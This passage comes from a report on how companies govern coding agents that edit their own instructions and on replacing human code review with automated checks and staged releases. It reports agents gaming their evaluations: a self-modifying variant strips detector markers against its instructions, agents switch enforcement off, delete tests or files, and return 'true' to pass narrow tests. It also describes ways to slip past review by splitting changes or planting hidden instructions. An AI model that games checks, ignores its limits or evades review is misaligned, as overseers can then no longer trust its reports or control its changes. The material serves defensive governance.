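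One variant removed the markers the detector relied on, although its instructions said not to change them. The detector could no longer recognise the fault, so the variant scored highly without solving the problem. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agent while it modified itself. Such cheating happened more often when they didn't hide the code.

The freedom to edit the log also helped a variant that reduced the fault without cheating. One of its ancestors had improved the logging, which made the fault easier to detect. Write protection on the log would have prevented that improvement as well as the cheating edit. A company could still get such improvements by letting the agent propose changes to its monitoring and having a person decide whether to accept them.

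Removing the markers resembles the tenth task at the shop, where the agent deletes the integration tests from the automated checks. Both can be explained without assuming that the agent wants to deceive anyone. In the experiment, selection favoured whatever scored well, and at the shop, the deletion makes two files consistent.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) calls the broader problem misevolution and traces it through an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. The paper emphasises that an agent can create new weaknesses without an attacker. Its concerns include whether an agent stays as safe after updating its own model, and whether it rejects tools from the internet that look useful but may be malicious. A review of AGENTS.md would not cover the model update or the choice of tools. If the agent adopts such a tool or saves a planted instruction to its memory, an attack that would have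 ended with the session can continue into later ones.

### Protecting the files that govern an agent

The shop can start by keeping AGENTS.md, skills and any shared memory under version control and naming a person who must approve changes to each. If Omar owns AGENTS.md, the agent's line about slow tests can't be merged until he approves it. Requiring a separate pull request for such edits helps, because a reviewer can easily miss one sentence among forty changed lines of code. If the shop lets Copilot approve pull requests, it should exclude these paths, since Copilot could otherwise approve instructions for itself.

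An owner also has to know which files agents read. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic from different instruction files in the same repository. In 16.1 percent of the pairs, an agent would have acted differently depending on which file it read. In the location-tracking project Dawarich, for example, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md name different programs for checking code formatting. Zarzycki found that of 2,388 repositories with both files, 1,540 have a CLAUDE.md that only refers to AGENTS.md. This simple remedy leaves one main text to protect.

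Version control is enough for files that give advice, as long as the agent loads only the approved version. Files that grant permissions need stronger protection, because an unapproved edit could remove the barrier meant to stop the agent. The shop should keep these files where the agent's account cannot write. A sentence in AGENTS.md forbidding edits to them might not stop the agent, since the agents in the deployment experiment ignored similar instructions when they switched `enforce` to false.

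File permissions are easy to set up badly. If Ruth marks a file as read-only, an agent that runs under her account may be able to restore its own right to edit it. The agent needs to run under a separate account with fewer rights, or in an isolated environment where an outside system copies in the settings at the start of each session. The instructions for Copilot's reviewer need the same protection, since the agent can otherwise edit them in the pull request under review.

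A delay between writing a skill and loading it gives somebody time to review it, but if nobody does, the delay only postpones the skill's effect. The shop could hold new skills for a day and check them for secrets and unexpected scripts before the agent can use them. A week would be too long, because consecutive versions of the skills that Wang and colleagues studied were typically less than three days apart, so the agent would often load a version it had already replaced.

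Testing each edit before it takes effect is hard because it requires many runs. If an agent completes 45 percent of a set of tasks, detecting whether a new skill raises or lowers that by ten points would take nearly 400 independent runs with the skill and as many without. This assumes the usual statistical standards of 5 percent significance and 80 percent power. Running the same tasks under both conditions, as SkillsBench does, could reduce the number of runs, but testing every sentence in AGENTS.md this way would still be impractical. Such tests make sense for a skill that many agents will share.

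Testing the agent's work with checks that the agent can't edit is more practical. At the shop, the release system would take the list of required tests from a protected place and itself record whether they ran. The line in AGENTS.md would then save the agent 25 minutes, and the worst result for the shop would be a rejected pull request. Experience with the Darwin Gödel Machine suggests protecting the logs as well as the tests. Hiding some tests from the agent would also make it harder for a skill to contain the answers.

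Expiry dates deal with the lines that nobody dares to delete. The shop could require every self-written instruction to include its source, a reason and a date:

```
Skip the integration tests for changes to texts only.
    added by:  Ruth's agent, 6 October 2026
    reason:    test database down, tests fail on every change
    expires:   13 October 2026
```

A script should remove the line on its expiry date, because an agent may not notice that the date has passed. Stating the reason also makes the mistake obvious, since an unavailable database justifies skipping the tests for a morning but not for a week, so Omar might reject the line as soon as he read it.

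Chakrabarti tested the value of recorded reasons by having a model maintain a prompt without knowing all the requirements the prompt had to meet. After 51 rounds, prompts without reasons were about three times as long as necessary, while those with reasons were almost exactly the necessary length. Both kinds met 44 percent of the requirements. In a small test on real repositories, agents that pruned an instruction file using reconstructed reasons ended up with 44.2 percent of its instructions followed in practice, compared with 37.6 percent for agents that pruned without them and 42.1 percent when the file was left alone. The reasons therefore mainly prevented bad deletions.

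Automatic expiry, like careless pruning, can remove a rule that is still needed. A ban on deploying from a laptop shouldn't vanish because nobody renewed it in time. Chakrabarti advises keeping a person involved in deletions and excluding instructions that matter for safety. The shop could let self-written shortcuts expire and keep prohibitions until their owner removes them.

### The case for letting small edits through

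Reviewing every self-edit would add to a queue that reviewers already can't keep up with. In Chakrabarti's repositories, instruction files gained a net 4.7 instructions per commit, excluding wholesale rewrites. If Omar had to review each instruction, he would soon approve them without reading them, and his approval would make them look more trustworthy than they were.

Many of these edits are also useful and easy to reverse. If the agent notes that the shop uses pnpm, the next session avoids a failed command. If the note is wrong, the command fails and somebody corrects it. Wang and colleagues found that revisions to skills modestly improved agents' finished work, as judged by people who didn't know which version the agent had used. If an edit had to wait two days for approval, the agent would keep making the mistake the edit was meant to fix.

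It is hard to decide which edits are small. "Skip the slow integration tests" looks like a time-saving tip, and a model that sorted edits by risk might well let it through. File paths help more, because a program can distinguish a notes file from a settings file without interpreting the text, but a note can still influence everything the agent does.

The shop can therefore base the decision on what the agent can do after a bad edit. If every change it proposes must pass protected tests and a human review, and it can't touch production or its own permissions, a bad note mostly wastes time. The shop could let such an agent edit its notes freely, log each edit, and have Omar read a sample once a week. An agent that restarts services at night without approval has no such safeguards. Even a short note can lead it to take a harmful action before anyone reads the note, so the shop should require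 approval for every edit to the agent's instructions.

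## Can checks on the change replace trust in its author?

In the example of the ten tasks, the integration tests would have blocked the renamed column no matter who renamed it, because a test only compares the code's result with an expected one. Static analysis, formal proof, staged release, monitoring and rollback don't depend on the author either. Companies need such checks more when agents write the code, because the agent merges that later needed a fix looked normal at merge time. Some companies now rely on these checks so heavily that they no longer require a person to review every change.

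### What each check shows

An automated test shows what the code does in a case that somebody chose. If the shop had a test that sent four slow queries a second to a database with 100 connections, the test would fail with a timeout of thirty seconds and pass with a timeout of five seconds.

Static analysis examines code without running it, so it also covers parts that no test reaches, but it finds only what its rules describe. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in pull requests to ten open-source projects. Nine free analysis tools with their standard settings found eight of them. Many of the defects broke rules specific to one project, such as which parts of the program may use which others, and a general tool can't have such rules built in. A commercial checker found all 31, but Wynter's company sells it.

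A formal proof shows mathematically that code satisfies a written specification in every case, and a program can check the proof. The specification can still be wrong or incomplete. For example, a proof that the order service always gives up after the configured time would hold whether that time was set to five seconds or thirty.

The remaining checks use evidence from real customers. In a staged release, the new version first serves a small share of customers, monitoring compares its results with the old version's, and a rollback restores the old version if the new one does worse. According to InfoQ (2026), engineers at the software company Rootly say their real review happens at this stage. They turn a feature on for their own team, then for a handful of customers, then 10 percent, and then everyone.

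### A staged release in numbers

Suppose an agent rewrites part of the shop's search page. Normally 0.1 percent of requests to the page fail, and the new version doubles that to 0.2 percent. The release system compares a group of requests to the new version with an equally large group to the old one. The shop wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the doubling, which statisticians call the power of the test. It also accepts a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where there is none, the significance level. Each group then needs this many requests:

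n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) / (0.002 − 0.001)² ≈ 23,500

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent and the 80 percent. In groups of this size, the shop would expect about 24 failures with the old version and 47 with the new one.

If the page receives 50 requests a second and 1 percent of them go to the new version, collecting 23,500 requests to that version takes 13 hours. With 10 percent, it takes 78 minutes. Either way, the fault causes about 24 additional failed requests before the rollback. If the shop had released the new version to everyone, the fault would have caused about 2,350 in the same 13 hours.

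Smaller faults take far longer to find. To detect a rise in the error rate from 0.1 to 0.11 percent, each group needs about 1.65 million requests, which takes 38 days at 1 percent of the traffic. Large numbers of changes are also a problem. If agents produced 200 changes a week and each request tested only one of them, about 16 percent of the shop's traffic would go to trial versions at any time. Even if all 200 changes were harmless, about five would by chance appear to raise the error rate, and somebody would have to investigate them.

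A staged release detects only what the team measures. *Moving Faster by Not Breaking Things*, Sheehy and Reed's account of how the internet company Akamai makes changes safely, advises teams to write down in advance what would count as success and failure. In their example, a change saves memory as intended but also causes slightly more failures in encrypted connections, so a team that watched only memory would call it a success.

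Ruth's timeout could pass the early stages of a staged release and then bring down the service at full release. Suppose there are four slow queries a second, as in the change board's calculation, and a share s of the traffic has the new timeout. The slow queries then hold 4 × (30s + 5(1 − s)) connections, or 20 + 100s. That is 30 connections at 10 percent of traffic and 70 at 50 percent, both within the database's limit, but 120 at 100 percent, which exceeds it. Before then, the error rate might even fall, because some slow queries would now have time to finish. The shop would see the danger at the 10 percent stage only if it monitored connections as well as errors and that stage included a busy hour.

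Some faults hardly show up in any short trial:

- A slow fault, such as a program that gradually uses up its memory, may take two weeks to cause a failure.
- A security hole causes no errors while ordinary customers use the page. It matters when an attacker finds it, and a rollback doesn't recover what the attacker has copied by then.
- A request that deletes old orders by mistake may finish without an error, so monitoring counts it as a success. A rollback restores the old code but not the deleted data, for which the shop needs a backup.

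### The author must not control the check

None of this evidence is reliable if a change's author can also alter the checks. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* warns that an agent whose change fails the automated checks can remove a test, skip a step, or add a command that makes a failing step count as passed. GitHub tells reviewers to look for changes to the required test coverage, tests that have been removed or skipped, checks that no longer run on every pull request, and steps that now run only under new conditions. Reviewers are told to block any change that weakens the checks until someone justifies it.

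An agent can also pass a check by removing what the check examines. Wynter had Claude Code repair the planted defects with three models of different sizes. Without outside feedback, the largest, Claude Fable 5.1, removed the defect in 44 of 125 runs by deleting or emptying a file that the pull request had added, or by undoing the renaming that was the purpose of the change. A measure based only on whether the defect was gone would have counted all of these as repairs. When the commercial checker reported the defects and also flagged missing files, the model did this in none of 125 runs, compared with 17 when Wynter turned off the missing-file warning. Wynter has a commercial interest, and the agents in this experiment couldn't compile the code or run tests, which gave them less to go on than an agent normally has.

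Agents don't seem to delete tests routinely in ordinary work. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano et al., 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories. For changes of the same size in the same repository, the odds that a pull request deleted tests were 23% to 49% lower when an agent had taken part, depending on the kind of work. The odds that it added tests were at least 50% higher. The sample contains only merged changes, though, so reviewers may already have rejected the agents' worst attempts.

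More tests help little if they repeat the author's mistake. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs written by models and asked five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to write tests for them. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code detected about 14 percent of the faults, while tests written in a fresh session from the task description alone detected 25 percent. Neither the number of tests nor the amount of code they ran explained the difference. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example in which a model that saw a faulty text comparison wrote a test requiring the wrong answer, while the correct version led to a test requiring the right one.

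A company can therefore improve its tests by having a separate session write them before the code exists. Even then, the tests in the experiment missed three quarters of the faults, although Konstantinou and colleagues had left out the most obvious faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) likewise found that tests based on a written specification detect more faults but still need a person to check the expected results.

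Agents also rely more on mocks, simple stand-ins for real components such as a database. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) puts the share at 36 percent for agents and 28 percent for other authors in the same repositories. Tests that use a mock database can't show what happens when the database runs out of connections unless someone programs the mock to simulate it.

GitHub recommends that the agent supply a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. This proves that the test responds to the change, but not that the new behaviour is right. If the agent wrongly changes a timeout to thirty seconds, a test that requires thirty seconds will still fail on the old code and pass on the new.

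Keeping checks out of the author's reach takes some maintenance. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes a company that runs its static analysis from a central place, which each repository calls through a short file. Every day, a program checks whether each repository still has the current version of that file and restores it if not.

### Companies that no longer require human review

*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, by the web hosting company Vercel, has the most detailed figures. Vercel found that people had approved more than half of the pull requests in one large repository without a comment. A model now classifies each change as low or high risk, and an agent approves the low-risk ones. None of the first 671 changes that skipped human review led to a revert, compared with 2 of 513 low-risk changes that a person had reviewed. The average time to merge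 fell from 29 hours to 10.9.

These figures are good evidence that skipping review did not cause frequent reverts among simple changes, but they don't show that it was harmless. At the reviewed group's rate, 671 changes would lead to two or three reverts, so having none could easily be luck. Authors could still ask for a review, and may have done so for the changes they were less sure of. Neither group's figures would include faults that nobody had noticed yet. Vercel also reports an incident that supports neither side, in which its model correctly marked a change as high-risk and a person then reviewed and approved it, causing an outage.

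Intercom, which makes customer service software, goes less far. Its *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that agents drive over 93 percent of the pull requests in its two main codebases, and that over 19 percent are approved without a human reviewer. The company releases small changes within minutes of merging so it can find and undo faulty ones quickly.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest programme, a system called RADAR that had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Engineers reverted these changes a third as often as others, and they caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Most of that difference is probably because RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe. A fairer comparison would be with human-reviewed changes that looked equally safe.

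RADAR runs automated checks but still takes the author into account. It first classifies a change as written by a person or a program. Meta's agent works from standard task descriptions called runbooks, and a runbook qualifies only if its earlier changes caused no incidents in the past 60 days and few reverts. People qualify partly through their role and experience. By default, only the safest 5 percent of human changes are eligible, compared with the safest 20 percent of changes from an ordinary runbook and 50 percent from one with a strong record. For the agent's changes, Meta has thus replaced trust in a person with reliance on the track record of a type of work, which resembles the use of pre-authorised standard changes.

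*10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included* describes a policy that Mirage, a software company, worked out with its auditors, Richey May, to reconcile its new process with SOC 2, whose wording doesn't mention a human approver. A model reviews low-risk changes, and anything other than a clear approval counts as a rejection. A person other than the author must approve high-risk changes. Every week, people review every change the model approved. Mirage has therefore postponed human review of low-risk changes. The weekly review can uncover gaps in the automation, but it comes too late to prevent a deletion. Mirage reports that the number of changes rose by 146 percent after adjusting for headcount, but this measures output, not quality. Another auditor might judge the policy differently.

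Two teams have gone much further. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI product for which the agent Codex wrote everything, including the tests, the automated checks and the monitoring dashboards. In five months, a team that grew from three engineers to seven merged about 1,500 pull requests, and the codebase reached about a million lines. People may review pull requests but don't have to, and few checks can block a merge. When a test fails intermittently, the team often runs it again instead of holding up the work. Lopopolo argues that such a team can correct mistakes easily but loses a lot by waiting, and adds that working this way would be irresponsible for a team that makes fewer changes.

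The product was an internal beta with hundreds of users, so its faults did less harm than faults in a shop's payment system would. Lopopolo reports the amount of code, the number of pull requests and an estimate that the work took a tenth of the usual time, but not a failure rate. Engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they had agents do that too.

At StrongDM, people neither write nor review the code, a bold choice for a product that manages user permissions. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that agents initially passed narrow tests by writing code that just returned "true". The team responded with scenarios, which describe what a user wants to achieve, and often kept them outside the codebase. Models then estimate how many of the observed attempts would satisfy the user. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026)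 compares the hidden scenarios to testing by an outside team. Willison, who had visited StrongDM, also questioned the cost, since McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI usage.

Agents also built the copies of services such as Slack and Google Docs that the scenarios run against. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that no person reviewed the code, wrote the test or built the copy. The objection about the copies is weaker than it sounds, because the team required them to work with popular software libraries for the real services, and the agents did not write those libraries. But McCarthy publishes no figures on failures, so outsiders can't tell how well the method works.

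All of these accounts come from the companies themselves, and several of the companies sell AI tools.

### Sorting changes by risk

Most of these companies decide how much review a change needs based on the damage it could do. The number of lines is a poor guide to that damage, as Ruth's timeout shows. The backup company Rewind uses size only as an upper limit. Its *Review is the bottleneck now* says its AI reviewers don't read changes above roughly ten thousand lines, because no reviewer can keep track of that much code at once.

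| Company | What decides the class | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel | A model reads the change, its title and its description | Changes to security, payments, data integrity or infrastructure; 100 or more changed files; files with designated owners |
| Mirage | A script checks which files changed | Infrastructure, login tokens, database structure, outside packages, and the script itself |
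| Rewind | Specialist AI reviewers report dangers | For example, wider access rights or a weaker separation between customers' data |
| Meta | The source of the change, a risk score and an AI review | Changes with a high score or a detected risk, or from a runbook with a bad record |

Checking changes against a list of files gives the same result every time, but it misses a dangerous edit to an ordinary file. A model can catch such an edit, though it makes mistakes. Vercel's model marks 92 percent of security changes as high-risk, so about one in twelve could go through without a reviewer. It also treats changes to tests as low-risk. Taken literally, this would let an agent delete a test without a person seeing it, which GitHub tells reviewers to block. Meta is more careful and excludes runbooks with "test" in their names.

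Anyone who can change the classes can change who reviews what. Benjamin Stark explains that at the software company Ona, one team owns the classification tool, and a senior manager must approve any change to its criteria or to the reviewing agent's prompt. Ona also treats replacing the model as a policy change.

The author can also influence the class through the description. People do this too. Sheehy and Reed begin with a commit labelled "Minor change, no review needed", which set off a major outage. Vercel's model must quote lines from the change before giving a verdict, so a harmless title alone should not decide the outcome. The company also removes invisible characters that could carry hidden instructions, and it never automatically approves changes from authors it doesn't trust.

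Splitting is harder to prevent. An agent that meets a limit of 100 files can open two pull requests with 60 files each. It may do this without intending to avoid review, because GitHub and many other guides recommend small pull requests. Vercel counts a new feature as low-risk while the switch that activates it is off. An agent could therefore merge a new payment method in ten low-risk changes, then activate it with an eleventh that switches "off" to "on". To prevent this, the shop could class the switch as high-risk and give every change in a task the class of the riskiest one. It would have to record the tasks outside the agent's control.

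Many projects have no such classes. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that changed both a program and the systems that deploy it. These pull requests would fall in Mirage's top class, but between 43.1 and 56.2 percent of them were merged without visible human review.

### Is the change wanted, and who will know about it?

A thirty-second timeout might pass every test and still be a bad idea, because the shop may prefer to show customers an error after five seconds than keep them waiting. No test can settle which is better, but a reviewer such as Omar can object to the purpose of a change. He also learns how the code is developing by reviewing it. Adams and colleagues describe review at Meta as a main way for engineers to coordinate their work.

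Vercel replies that review mixes two activities: alignment, which is agreeing on what to build and how, and verification, which is confirming that the result works. The company argues that most changes to a mature codebase need only verification, and that people can agree on the rest before anybody writes code. This is reasonable for a correction to the documentation, but less convincing for a change that begins with an alert at ten past three, when nobody has agreed on anything. Agents also make decisions during the work that the original task didn't mention, such as choosing the number thirty.

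Companies have found other ways to spread knowledge. A team at Google Cloud holds weekly sessions where developers share patterns their agents have found. At Vercel, people still voluntarily reviewed 43 percent of low-risk changes, partly to share knowledge, according to the company, but 70 percent of those reviews contained no comments. Lopopolo's team writes its decisions and plans into the repository, where agents and people can read them. This preserves the information, but reading a document doesn't give people the understanding they would get from working through a change.

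*Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's website about OpenAI's account, argues that automated checks should direct human attention to where it matters most and need not eliminate it. At the shop, Omar could stop approving spelling corrections and spend that time discussing how the order service uses its database. It is still unknown whether a few such discussions are enough to keep a codebase understandable. Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how the structure of a program written entirely by agents holds up over years.
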